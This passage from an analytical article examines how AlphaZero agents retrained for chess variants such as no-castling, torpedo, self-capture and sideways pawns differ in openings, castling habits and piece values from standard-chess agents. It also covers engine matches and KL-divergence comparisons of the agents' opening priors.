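|---|---|---|
| Chennai 2020, no castling, blitz | 27 | 23 (85%) |
| Dortmund 2021, no castling | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Dortmund 2022, no castling | 12 | 5 (42%) |
| Dortmund 2023, no castling | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Dortmund 2021, standard chess | 45 | 13 (29%) |

Across the three Dortmund events, 15 of 28 no-castling games (54%) were decisive. The difference from the standard tournament is about twice its standard error, so it may well be real. But the players were different, and the yearly share of decisive games ranges from 25% to 75%. Even a real difference wouldn't show that old habits were responsible, since the retrained agent also draws less without castling.

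Some later games contain the moves that the agent recommended in Chennai. Dmitrij Kollars beat Michael Adams in 2022 with an early pawn move to f3 (Sparkassen Chess Trophy, *Kollars and Eljanov win intense tournaments*, 2022). That pawn can shelter a king on f2, but it also supports a pawn on e4. Kramnik pushed his h-pawn to h5 in a 2023 win against Pavel Eljanov (ChessBase, 2023). At least some strong players seem to have adapted within a few years.

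### What removing the castling rights changes

A standard chess program can play no-castling chess without new code, because it can load a starting position from a FEN, a line of text that lists the pieces, the side to move, the castling rights and a few other details. In the normal starting position, the castling field is KQkq, where the capital letters stand for White's kingside and queenside castling and the lowercase letters for Black's. If a dash replaces those letters, the program generates no castling moves for either side, and in a network like AlphaZero's or Leela's, the four input channels for castling rights are set to zero.

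Standard training games almost never combine empty castling channels with pieces on their home squares. Empty channels usually occur with a king already on g1 or c1, a king that has had to move, or a late position with few pieces left. From such positions, a network could learn that a king without castling rights is usually safe, or that one still in the centre is usually in trouble. It could not learn from either pattern how to develop 16 pieces per side from their home squares when neither side can castle.

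Stockfish has a different problem because its NNUE takes only the placement of the pieces as input, and so gives the same evaluation whether or not castling is legal. The search has to account for the ban by examining lines in which castling never happens.

One can also remove castling rights by playing moves. Chess for All Ages' *CCC No-castling Events* (2021) describes how Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship did this. Each side brought out a knight, moved the rook beside it to the empty square and back, returned the knight, and did the same on the other wing. After eight moves per side, all the pieces were on their original squares, but neither side could castle.

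For Leela, this method may make a difference, because its network receives several recent positions as well as the current one, and a FEN contains only the current one. LCZero's *CCCC Leela Komodo event for 3rd place* (2018), a post on the project's blog, calls it a "big mistake" to load variant positions by FEN and warns that Leela underperforms in them. The missing history may be part of the reason, but those positions were stranger than no-castling chess (in one, White has seven knights). A history of knights and rooks moving back and forth is also not typical of the training data.

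### Engine matches without castling

No one seems to have systematically tested a standard-chess network in no-castling chess, either by playing it against the agent retrained for that variant or by comparing its results with and without a particular habit. The Computer Chess Championship held four no-castling events in 2020 and 2021, but they are poor evidence. According to a post on Chess for All Ages, the organizers forced White's first real move, and Black castled normally in the first game of one event. White kept its castling rights in the last two events. The post gives no scores.

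Kai Laskos described a better-controlled match in *AlphaZero No Castling Chess* (2019), a computer-chess forum discussion. He had two standard-trained Leela networks play 200 games under each set of rules, with one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds a move and some randomness in the first five moves. He also tried a version in which only Black couldn't castle.

| Rules | Newer network's wins, losses and draws | Newer network's score | White's score |
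|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 39, 4, 157 | 58.8% | about 55% |
| No castling | 43, 4, 153 | 59.8% | about 55% |
| No castling for Black only | 83, 22, 95 | 65.3% | 72.8% |

Banning castling for both sides changed the results very little. The newer network led by 61 Elo in standard chess and 69 without castling, with a margin of error above 20 points in both cases. The share of draws fell from 78.5% to 76.5%, which could easily be chance.

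These results do not show whether the networks adapted well. Both had learned from standard chess, so any habit they shared would weaken them about equally and largely cancel out of the score. The results could have been the same even if both had wasted three moves preparing to castle. Henk Drost, another member of the forum, suspected that the ban would favour Stockfish over Leela because it makes the game sharper. A match between engines with different weaknesses might reveal more, but the discussion contains no test of his idea.

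When only Black lost the right to castle, White's score rose from about 55% to 72.8%, equivalent to roughly 135 Elo. Another post in *AlphaZero No Castling Chess* reports a similar match between Stockfish 10 and Fat Fritz, a neural-network engine. White won 58 games and drew 42, and Black won none. An earlier experiment by Chess for All Ages estimated that castling is worth about a pawn. An engine trained on standard chess is therefore right to value castling highly when its opponent can still castle. If neither side can castle, the disadvantage mostly cancels out, although both kings are still harder to protect.

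Two published games from a small 2021 match suggest that search can find some of the new patterns. Chessqueen (2021), in *Has anybody done a Non Castling matches between top Engines*, set the castling field to a dash and played Stockfish 14 against Dragon 2.5 from the starting position. Dragon, like Stockfish, combines alpha-beta search with a small evaluation network. All ten games were draws, but with so few, the true share of decisive games could still be as high as a quarter.

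In the tenth game, Dragon advanced its h-pawn on move 7, moved its king to f1 on move 10 and to g1 on move 13, and then brought the h1 rook out through h4 to c4. This closely resembles the retrained agent's play, although Dragon had never trained for the variant. In the seventh game, the engines exchanged queens on move 16, and Stockfish left its king on e1 until move 42. A king in the centre is usually in less danger once the queens are gone, so this may not have been a mistake.

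These moves came from engines set to search 30 half-moves deep, so they aren't evidence of which moves a standard-trained policy network would rank highest without search. Stefan Pohl, who builds opening collections for engine tests, provides a rough indication of how much ordinary opening play remains possible without castling. He took openings from games between strong human players and removed every line in which someone castled, which cut his six-move collections by about a quarter. The remaining lines are still legal, but their familiar moves may no longer be the best ones, as 4. Nf3 shows.

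## AlphaZero retrained with delayed castling, self-capture and new pawn moves

Tomašev and colleagues trained eight more agents, each for a different small rule change, with the same settings as the no-castling agent. None was trained on standard chess, so any similarity between their play and a standard-chess program's must come from the rules the games share or from the way AlphaZero learns.

All eight rule sets allow castling, although one allows it only from move 11. The study prints three main lines of 20 moves for each variant, which makes six kings per variant. Counting how many of them castle, and when, gives this table:

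| Variant | Rule change | Kings that castle | On moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed castling | No castling in the first ten moves | 5 of 6 | 11 to 17 |
| Stalemate as a win | Stalemating the opponent wins | 6 of 6 | 4 to 8 |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 6 of 6 | 4 to 13 |
| One-square pawns | Pawns never advance two squares | 6 of 6 | 7 to 18 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 5 of 6 | 7 to 13 |
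| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from their first two ranks | 6 of 6 | 6 to 14 |
| Backward pawns | Pawns may also step back one square, as far as their starting rank | 5 of 6 | 5 to 20 |
| Sideways pawns | Pawns may also step one square left or right | 6 of 6 | 7 to 14 |

Altogether, 45 of the 48 kings castle. Two of the exceptions are Black kings that stay near the centre after the queens have been exchanged, when they are in less danger. The third is in torpedo chess, where Black advances the h-pawn to h4 and then walks the king to g7 although castling is legal. Black's king takes the same route in the no-castling agent's line after 1. e4. Three lines per variant is a small sample, but the result is lopsided enough to show that castling is worthwhile under a wide range of rules.

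### Waiting for castling

When the rules ban castling for the first ten moves, the agent mostly waits until it can castle. In its main line after 1. e4, both players have moved the bishop and knight out of the way by move 4, so under standard rules either could castle almost immediately. They spend the next six moves repositioning their queens, making small pawn moves and advancing slowly on the queenside. Black castles on move 11, the first legal opportunity, and White castles on move 12. Neither side captures until move 14.

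A temporary ban on castling makes it worthwhile to keep the centre closed, because the king can castle to safety within a few moves. The agent trained under a permanent ban instead opens the centre on move 4 of its line after 1. e4.

Kramnik describes the same pattern in the wider set of games. Castling is so strong that nearly all of AlphaZero's preferred lines still include it, but later. He finds the resulting slow, closed positions less attractive and worries that they could lead to more draws. White scored 51.0% at one second a move, against 51.8% in standard chess.

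One published sample game doesn't follow this plan, and castling makes little difference to it. White moves the queen to a4 on move 4, a slightly indirect move that may partly be a way of waiting. The players then trade queens early, Black's king goes to f7, and White doesn't castle until move 23.

For a transferred network, the ten-move castling ban would therefore be a much milder test than a permanent one. The retrained agent also prepares to castle, so a transferred network that does the same mainly has trouble with the timing.

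### Stalemate as a win

A player who is not in check but has no legal move is in stalemate, which is a draw in standard chess but a win in the variant for the player who forces it. This changes the result of one of the most basic endgames. Suppose White has a king on f6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. Moving the king to e6 protects the pawn and stalemates Black, which wins in the variant. Under standard rules White can only draw, because every other move loses the pawn.

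Kramnik expected the rule to produce many more decisive games and was surprised that it didn't. In the forum discussion *Chess variants made with help from alpha zero article*, Alayan Feh gives the figures:

| Share of decisive games | Standard chess | Stalemate as a win |
|---|---|---|
| One second a move | 11.80% | 13.94% |
| One minute a move | 2.1% | 2.9% |

*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports that the number of draws falls by 2.4% at the faster speed and 0.8% at the slower. At one minute a move, the difference is 8 games in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Kramnik attributes the small effect to the defender usually having enough resources in the middlegame to avoid the endgames that the rule has made losing.

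Stalemate ends 37.2% of decisive games at one second a move and 31% at one minute. These figures overstate its importance, because checkmate earns the agent no more than stalemate and both are often available, for example with a king and queen against a bare king. At the faster speed, stalemate ends about 5% of all games, but the share of decisive games is only about 2 percentage points higher than in standard chess, so more than half of the stalemates probably came in games that checkmate would have won anyway.

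The rule barely changes the opening. An agent has to learn new endgames but can reach them through the same first 20 moves.

### Why the Berlin Defence returns

After 1. e4, the agent trained with stalemate as a win chooses the Berlin Defence, the solid opening that depends on castling. Its line reaches the same position as the standard agent's favorite line after White's 11th move, with two of Black's moves in a different order. The self-capture agent also plays the Berlin and reaches the same position as the other two after eight moves by each side, but then it develops a knight, while they advance the d-pawn.

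Both agents must have learned this opening independently, because each started with random weights and trained only on its own games. Neither rule change interferes with castling, which the Berlin depends on. Stalemate is still far off on move 8, and self-capture achieves little there. The agents therefore faced nearly the same opening problem as the standard agent and learned the same opening.

They weren't bound to find it, since some of McGrath and colleagues' standard training runs settled on 3...a6 instead. But all three agents had the same network design and training settings, which might favor one good solution over another.

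Among the other agents that may castle, none has the Berlin as its main line after 1. e4:

- The delayed-castling agent plays 2. Bc4 instead of heading for the Berlin, which needs White to castle on move 4.
- The torpedo and semi-torpedo agents answer 1. e4 with 1...c5, the Sicilian Defence.
- The backward-pawn agent chooses the French Defence.
- The sideways-pawn agent also starts with 1...c5, but follows it with a setup that would look odd in standard chess.

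The agent limited to one-square pawn moves cannot play 1. e4. Retrained agents thus relearn castling in almost every variant, but relearn this opening only where the rules for early castling and pawn moves are unchanged.

### Capturing one's own pieces

Self-capture adds many legal moves, but the agent seldom uses them. It still tends to keep its material, except for pawns that are in the way. At one second a move, self-captures occur in 52.5% of games but make up only 0.7% of all moves. The captured piece is a pawn in 86.9% of cases, a bishop in 5.3%, a knight in 4.5%, a rook in 2.3% and a queen in 1%. The agent's captures of its own queen were mostly unnecessary and came in positions that were already won, since it gains nothing by winning quickly. At one minute a move, 42% of games contain a self-capture, and 95% of those captures take a pawn.

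The position below is from a self-capture game, after Black's 15th move. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's.

```
8  r . b . . b k .
7  p p . . . p . .
6  . . n . r n . .
5  q . . p p . B .
4  . . P . . . . P
3  P . . . P . . .
2  . P Q N . P P .
1  . . K R . B . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has given up a knight for Black's g- and h-pawns. White's own pawn on h4 blocks the rook on h1 from attacking Black's king. In standard chess, White would have to advance or exchange that pawn to open the file. With self-capture, the rook takes the pawn with 16. Rxh4 and immediately threatens the king.

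White could have opened the h-file a move earlier by capturing its own pawn on h2. The agent advanced the pawn first, which provoked a pawn move from Black and put the rook on the fourth rank, where it controls more squares. Later, White's king escaped mate by capturing its own pawn on b2. The game ended in a draw.

In standard chess, a king's own pieces can trap it, but self-capture lets the king escape by taking one of them. In one game, White gives a check on h7 that would normally be mate, but Black's king gets away by capturing its own rook on f8. The agent still castles in all three main lines, so self-capture doesn't replace castling as a way to protect the king.

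Self-capture also turns some drawn endgames into wins. In one of Kramnik's examples, White has a bishop and a pawn on b7, and Black draws easily under standard rules. With self-capture, White moves the bishop to c8 and then takes it with the pawn, which promotes to a queen. In another of his examples, a wall of pawns keeps White's king out in standard chess, but with self-capture the king gets through by taking one of its own pawns.

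Self-capture has a smaller effect in the opening. Kramnik found a line after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 that is much better for White in standard chess but equal with self-capture. White attacks Black's queen on h4 with a pawn, and the queen escapes by capturing its own pawn on h7, which also opens the h-file for Black. But both sides have better moves earlier in the line, so it doesn't replace the Berlin Defence.

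### New pawn moves

Pawns decide which squares a player controls and which weaknesses last, so changes to their movement affect much more of the game. The agents also use the new moves more often than self-captures:

| Variant | Games with a new move, one second | Games with a new move, one minute | Share of all moves, one second | White's score, one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-capture | 52.5% | 42% | 0.7% | 52.6% |
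| Semi-torpedo | 88% | 83% | 1.2% | 53.6% |
| Torpedo | 94% | 94% | 2.4% | 56.8% |
| Backward pawns | 96.3% | 97% | not published | 51.1% |
| Sideways pawns | 99.6% | 100% | 11.4% | 52.8% |

In a game of 70 moves per side, these shares would amount to about one self-capture, three torpedo moves or 16 sideways moves.

**One-square pawns.** Without the initial two-square advance, attacks take longer to build up and draws become more common. The agent still puts pawns in the centre. In its main line after 1. e3, White's pawn reaches e4 on move 4 and another reaches c4 on move 7, while Black plays ...e6 and then ...e5. The agent reaches a familiar setup in more moves, as it does when it walks its king to safety. Kramnik found that the resulting middlegames usually look ordinary.

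Some tactical habits change when pawns can move only one square at a time. In one line, Black moves a knight to a5 while another stands on c5. In standard chess this would lose a piece, because White could attack both knights by advancing the b-pawn from b2 to b4. With one-square pawns, that advance takes two turns, so the knight move is fine. A standard-trained policy that avoids it would be rejecting a sound move because of a reply that is illegal in this variant.

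The slower pace also leaves more choice. The entropy of the first 20 half-moves is 38.95 nats, compared with 28.58 in standard chess. This is equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely moves at each turn instead of about 4.2, even though this variant has fewer legal moves.

In **Torpedo** chess, a pawn can advance two squares at any stage, which makes passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawns ahead of them on their own or neighbouring files) very hard to stop. At one second a move, 28.7% of games include a promotion by a two-square move. The side with the initiative benefits most, and White's score of 56.8% is the highest of any variant.

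The new pawn moves in torpedo chess influence play even when neither side makes them. According to Kramnik, both sides arrange their pawns to block enemy advances or to capture an advancing pawn *en passant*, as if it had moved only one square. He thinks this favors early control of the centre and makes it harder to play openings that concede the centre first and attack it later. The standard advice to save an attacked piece also becomes less reliable. In one game, Black lets a knight be captured to keep an advanced pawn, and still draws.

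In **semi-torpedo** chess, pawns can also move two squares from their third rank, so a pawn on h3 can go straight to h5. A small pawn move that is usually defensive therefore also prepares an attack. The rule changes the Sveshnikov Sicilian, which remains the main line for the agent trained without castling. After White's usual bishop move to g5, Black can chase a knight to the edge and then advance the d-pawn from d6 to d4 in one move. The semi-torpedo agent evaluates the resulting position as equal, so White's usual move no longer keeps an advantage. Endgames change less than in full torpedo chess because pawns that have advanced further move normally.

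**Backward pawns.** Pawns can't move backward in standard chess, so advancing one may leave squares that no pawn can ever guard again. If pawns can retreat, a player can advance them to use the space, then bring them back when the king or a weak square needs protection. Kramnik thought this might help attackers as well as defenders. Defenders seem to gain more in AlphaZero's games, since White's score falls to 51.1% at one second a move and this is one of the two most drawish variants.

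The agent strongly prefers the French Defence, in which Black answers 1. e4 with 1...e6 and then 2...d5. The opening's usual drawback is that Black's pawns shut in the c8 bishop. In this variant, Black can put that bishop on b7 and later move the d-pawn back from d5 to d6, which opens the long diagonal. According to the annotation to one sample game, this retreat is Black's main way of equalizing. White also retreats a pawn in the main line, where the e-pawn reaches e5 on move 4 and returns to e4 on move 10.

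The agent's choice shows that standard judgements about openings can depend on rules that seem largely unrelated. A standard-trained network could underrate the French here because it has learned that the bishop usually stays shut in.

Kramnik calls **sideways pawns** the most "alien" of the variants. Players can repair almost any pawn formation by moving pawns sideways, so no pawn weakness is permanent. But repairs take time, which the opponent can use to gain some other advantage. AlphaZero's games tend to depend more on concrete calculation than on lasting features of the position.

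In AlphaZero's main line after 1. e4, Black pushes a pawn to a5 on move 6, which ignores the centre and leaves a hole on b5 that Black's pawns could never guard in standard chess. On move 15, the same pawn steps sideways to b5 and fills the hole. The push to a5 would look like a positional mistake in standard chess, but here it prepares a useful regrouping.

Endgames change just as much. Kramnik gives a position in which White's pawn on b7 faces a rook and White would lose under standard rules. The pawn steps sideways to c7, the rook follows it to the c-file, and the pawn steps again to d7. Black can't stop it from promoting, and White wins.

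Some standard openings also fail. White does so well in games from the Chigorin Defence that the opening appears to be refuted, and White won every game in a smaller sample played at one minute a move. White wins by gradually converting a long-term advantage rather than by a quick tactic, so a player trained on standard chess might not notice the problem until it was too late.

### What the pieces are worth

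Players often judge exchanges by giving each piece a value in pawns. A common system gives 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. To see how the new rules affect these values, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a simple model to positions from the games at one second a move. It predicts the result from the number of pieces alone:

g(s) = tanh(w₀ + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q)

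Here d_P is the number of pawns the player to move has minus the number the opponent has, and the other differences are defined the same way for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Each w is a weight, except w₀, which is a constant. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, keeps the prediction between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. For example, if w₀ were zero and the weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 1.9 for a queen, an extra pawn would give a prediction of about 0.20 and an extra queen about 0.96.

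The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimize the average of (z − g(s))², where z is the actual result. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns, so a pawn is always worth 1:

| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Delayed castling | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
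| One-square pawns | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Self-capture | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Backward pawns | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Sideways pawns | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Giving up a knight for two pawns loses 3.05 − 2 = 1.05 pawns by the standard values. It loses only 0.25 in torpedo chess, and with sideways pawns it gains 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* likewise reports that the sideways-pawn agent often rates two pawns as good compensation for a knight or bishop. Kramnik also saw it give up a rook for a pawn and a bishop or knight. When the piece is a bishop, that trade loses 1.30 pawns by the standard values but only 0.01 with sideways pawns (2.99 against 2.98).

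Piece values are measured in pawns, so if pawns become stronger, the values of the other pieces fall even if those pieces are no weaker. With sideways pawns, all four pieces lose between 38% and 47% of their value, which suggests that most of the change is in the pawn.

These exchanges would usefully test a transferred network. If it kept refusing to give up a knight for two pawns in sideways chess, it would be following a rule of thumb from standard chess that doesn't apply to the retrained agent. But a difference of 0.2 pawns is small for such a rough method, so the refusals might not weaken its play much.

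The model gives a piece the same value wherever it stands and at every stage of the game. It also ignores combinations, such as the extra strength of having both bishops. A player may have a material lead partly because they were already winning, so the weights don't isolate what the extra piece contributed. The games are longer and less varied than human games, and all the positions from one game share a single result, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated positions would. The study gives no margins of error for the values. The main evidence supporting them is that the standard-chess estimates are close to the systems players already use.

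The rook's value in standard chess, 5.63, is the least convincing of these estimates. It may be too high, which would account for some of the apparent drop when castling is removed. Without castling, the rook's value falls 11% to 5.02, while the knight loses 3%, the bishop 6% and the queen almost nothing. Rooks could be less useful there because they take longer to leave the corner, but their value falls even further, to 4.76, when stalemate counts as a win and castling is still allowed. The standard estimate is also the highest rook value in the table and lies above the 4.5 to 5.5 pawns that most systems give a rook.

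## How closely standard AlphaZero's opening choices match those of the retrained agents

Tomašev and colleagues compared the priors of their standard and retrained agents, but never played the standard agent against the retrained ones. They measured how likely one agent would be to choose the opening lines that another prefers. Priors only capture an agent's preferences before searching, and McGrath and colleagues point out that the move with the highest prior is not necessarily the one AlphaZero plays after searching.

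### Measuring the difference between two agents' openings

Let p(s) be the probability that one agent's prior gives to a sequence of opening moves s, and q(s) the probability that another agent gives to the same sequence. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln [p(s) / q(s)]

This divergence is the average of ln p(s) − ln q(s) over sequences drawn from p. It is zero if both agents assign the same probability to each sequence, and it grows as q assigns lower probability to sequences that are likely under p. Like entropy, it is measured in nats. The divergence for a whole opening is the sum of the contributions from each half-move.

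Tomašev and colleagues estimated each divergence from 10,000 sequences sampled from p. They don't state how long these sequences are, but they use 20 half-moves when they measure the entropy of the same priors, so the length is probably the same. On that assumption, dividing the divergence by 20 and taking the exponential shows how many times likelier a typical move is under p than under q:

| Rule change | Agent that supplies the sequences (p) | Divergence in nats | Typical ratio per half-move |
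|---|---|---|---|
| Stalemate as a win | retrained | 2.50 | 1.13 |
| Stalemate as a win | standard | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Self-capture | standard | 5.24 | 1.30 |
| Delayed castling | retrained | 7.17 | 1.43 |
| Semi-torpedo | standard | 10.35 | 1.68 |
| Backward pawns | standard | 11.70 | 1.80 |
| Torpedo | standard | 11.89 | 1.81 |
| No castling | retrained | 13.19 | 1.93 |
| One-square pawns | retrained | 20.28 | 2.76 |
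| Sideways pawns | standard | 24.23 | 3.36 |

For no-castling chess, 13.19/20 ≈ 0.66 and exp(0.66) ≈ 1.9, so the standard agent gives a typical move of the no-castling agent about half the probability that the no-castling agent gives it. These ratios multiply over 20 half-moves, making a typical no-castling line about 500,000 times less likely under the standard agent's prior than under the no-castling agent's.

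The divergence is largest under rules that add many pawn moves or impose the tightest restrictions. Self-capture also adds many legal moves, but its divergence is low. Tomašev and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the agent plays those moves.

Where the sequences come from the retrained agent, one can also work out how much probability the standard agent gives its moves in absolute terms. Adding the divergence to the retrained agent's entropy gives the average of −ln q(s), and dividing by 20 turns this into a typical probability per move:

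| Rule change | Typical probability from the retrained agent | Typical probability from the standard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stalemate as a win | 23% | 21% |
| Delayed castling | 25% | 17% |
| No castling | 25% | 13% |
| One-square pawns | 14% | 5% |

A player choosing at random among the legal moves of standard chess would give each one a probability of about 4%. In no-castling chess, the standard agent gives the retrained agent's moves about three times that probability. When pawns can move only one square at a time, it gives them barely more than 4%, though much of its probability goes to two-square advances that are illegal in that variant.

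These averages don't show where in the opening the agents disagree. A total of 13.19 nats could come from 20 half-moves that are each about half as likely under the standard prior, or from 17 half-moves on which the agents agree perfectly and three that are each about 80 times less likely under the standard prior. The no-castling agent's main lines look more like the second case, since they follow standard openings for several moves before an unusual king or h-pawn move. But there are only three of those lines, and search chose their moves.

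### Which agent supplies the lines

The divergence depends on the order of p and q. Suppose the standard agent gives two openings a probability of 0.5 each, while a retrained agent gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence is 1.27 nats when the sequences come from the standard agent, because half of them use an opening that the retrained agent rarely plays. It is only 0.60 nats when they come from the retrained agent, because nearly all of them use an opening that the standard agent plays half the time.

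Sequences from the standard agent are therefore better for finding carried-over habits, while those from the retrained agent are better for finding new ideas that the standard agent would overlook.

Tomašev and colleagues could not always choose the direction of the divergence. If p includes a move that is illegal under q's rules, q(s) is zero for some sequences and the divergence is infinite. The sequences therefore have to come from the standard agent when a rule adds moves, and from the retrained agent when a rule removes them. Only the stalemate rule leaves the legal moves unchanged, so it allows both directions.

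The 24.23 nats for sideways pawns and the 13.19 nats for no castling therefore measure different things. The no-castling figure shows that the standard agent undervalues many of the retrained agent's choices, but it doesn't directly show how many of the standard agent's preferred moves the retrained agent has dropped.

### Probability on moves that only one agent can play

Part of each divergence comes from the change in legal moves itself. Let m be the share of q's probability that falls on moves legal under both sets of rules, and let q′ be those probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. For any shared move,

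ln (p/q) = ln (p/q′) − ln m

The last term adds to the divergence even if the two agents agree completely about the shared moves. Suppose again that the standard agent gives 0.8 to castling and 0.1 to each of two other moves, while the no-castling agent gives those two moves 0.5 each. The divergence is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 nats. All of it comes from castling, because the standard agent's probabilities for the other two moves, rescaled to sum to 1, are also 0.5 each.

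The same effect appears on the first move when pawns can move only one square. The standard agent assigns 38% probability to 1. d4, which is illegal in that variant. That move alone contributes at least −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.48 nats, before counting 1. e4 and the other two-square advances.

The delayed-castling agent can be used to estimate how much illegal castling moves add to the no-castling agent's divergence. Delayed-castling chess bans castling for exactly the first 20 half-moves, so the two agents have the same legal moves during that period. Yet the delayed-castling agent's divergence is 7.17 nats, against 13.19 for the no-castling agent. The standard agent probably gives castling at least as much probability in the delayed-castling lines, where both sides tend to clear the way for castling early and then wait. If so, illegal castling moves account for at most 7.17 nats of the no-castling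 divergence, and at least 6 nats come from different choices among other moves.

The standard policy network's opening preferences fit a game in which castling becomes legal on move 11 much better than one in which it is never legal, even though the same options are available in both games for the first ten moves. This is good evidence that those preferences depend on the prospect of castling later.

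When a rule adds moves, the illegal-move term seems to be small, with most of the difference between the agents coming from moves that both can play. Sideways moves make up 11.4% of all moves in one-second games of the variant that allows them. If they took the same share of the retrained agent's probability at each half-move of the opening, they would contribute 20 × −ln 0.886 ≈ 2.4 nats, a tenth of the total. By the same estimate, self-captures contribute about 0.14 of 5.24 nats.

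The study compares each agent's prior under its own rules, so the standard agent presumably had its castling channels switched on. A standard network transferred to no-castling chess would have them switched off, which could move its probabilities towards those of the no-castling agent or in some other direction.

### How much could be chance

Two AlphaZero agents trained under identical rules would also diverge to some extent, because each starts with different random weights and learns from different games. Tomašev and colleagues trained only one network per set of rules, so they have no baseline for this divergence.

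The four standard training runs of McGrath and colleagues give some idea of its size. These are the priors for three of Black's replies to 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5:

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (the Berlin) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

When all other replies are grouped together, the divergence between runs 1 and 2 at this position is 3.2 nats with run 1 as p and 2.5 nats with run 2 as p. Runs 1 and 4, which prefer the same reply, differ by less than 0.01 nats. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two main replies, so even a large divergence may not reduce playing strength.

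The divergence over whole openings weights each position by how often p reaches it. If one sequence in ten reached this position, its 3.2 nats would add about 0.3 to the total. Other positions where training could settle on either of two good moves would add more. The runs also differ in how widely they spread their first-move choices, with effective numbers of moves between 6.8 and 8.1 in the three runs for which McGrath and colleagues give the entropy.

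The stalemate agent is the nearest thing to a second standard run, because its rule hardly affects the first 20 half-moves. Its divergence of about 2.5 nats combines chance differences between training runs with a small effect of the rule. This figure probably understates how far apart chance alone can push two runs, because this agent and the standard one both settled on the Berlin, and runs that disagreed there would diverge more. The no-castling figure is more than five times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain most of it. Chance could easily account for half of the self-capture agent's 5.24 nats.

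### Counting the moves a standard player must add

Tomašev and colleagues also estimated how many more candidate moves a standard player would need to consider in a variant. They devised this second measure because players can't tell from a divergence in nats how much opening theory they would need to relearn.

They first combine the retrained agent's probabilities p with the standard agent's probabilities q by taking the larger value for each move and rescaling:

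rᵢ = max(pᵢ, qᵢ) / Σⱼ max(pⱼ, qⱼ)

The number of additional candidates is the effective number of moves in this combined list minus the effective number for the standard agent alone:

additional = exp(H(r)) − exp(H(q))

Suppose the retrained agent gives three moves probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the standard agent gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the larger probability for each move gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 after rescaling to sum to one. The effective number of moves is 2.4 for this combined list and 1.9 for the standard agent's list, so the standard agent needs about 0.5 additional candidates. The result is below one because the standard agent already gave the retrained agent's favorite move some probability.

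Moves to which neither agent gives much probability can have a larger effect on the measure. Suppose both agents give the same move a probability of 0.7, and each spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over ten other moves, with no overlap between the two sets of ten. Each agent has an effective number of about 3.7 moves and the combined list has 7.9, which makes 4.3 additional candidates. That is more than eight times as many as in the previous example, even though these agents have the same top move and the agents in that example did not.

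That example also contradicts an inequality that Tomašev and colleagues claim to have proved. They say the combined number can't exceed the sum of the two separate numbers, but 7.9 is more than 3.7 + 3.7 ≈ 7.4. Their proof relies on x ln x always increasing with x, which is false for small probabilities. The error doesn't affect their results, because they calculate the averages directly from the definition.

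They sampled 10,000 sequences from each retrained agent and averaged the number of additional candidates at every half-move, which shows when the agents differ as well as by how much:

- **One-square pawns.** The difference is large from the start. The retrained agent gives 60% of its probability to 1. d3, 1. e3, 1. c3 and 1. h3, while the standard agent gives these moves 13% altogether. The number of additional candidates slowly falls as pawns leave their starting rank and the loss of the two-square advance matters less.
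- **Torpedo.** On the first move the number is negative, at −1.8. The retrained agent gives 66% to 1. d4, which is also the standard agent's top choice at 38%. The standard agent already considers a broader set of moves than it needs.
- **Self-capture.** The number rises slowly through the opening. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that more self-captures become reasonable as the middlegame approaches.
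- **Stalemate as a win.** The number starts near zero and also drifts upwards, presumably because some positions lead to endgames that the rule has changed.

The torpedo result also shows a limitation of the measure, which counts moves that a standard player should add but not moves the player should drop. A standard player already has 1. d4 on the list but would still usually choose another move. A low or negative value therefore doesn't rule out carried-over habits.

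### One rule change, different effects on different openings

Neither measure shows whether an unsuitable opening loses points. Tomašev and colleagues had the agents play games from four slightly dubious openings, which gives some evidence on this. They ran the test under every rule change except one-square pawns, because the openings need two-square advances.

| Opening | Results compared with standard chess |
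|---|---|
| Dutch Defence (1. d4 f5) | Better for White in torpedo and with stalemate as a win, but not without castling |
| Chigorin Defence (1. d4 d5 2. c4 Nc6) | Apparently refuted with sideways pawns; harder for Black in torpedo and without castling, but not with stalemate as a win |
| Alekhine Defence (1. e4 Nf6) | Less sound under every new rule, with many more decisive games in torpedo, with sideways pawns and without castling |
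| King's Gambit (1. e4 e5 2. f4) | Still favors Black under every rule; White's winning chances are somewhat better in torpedo and without castling, and the opening looks worst with sideways pawns |

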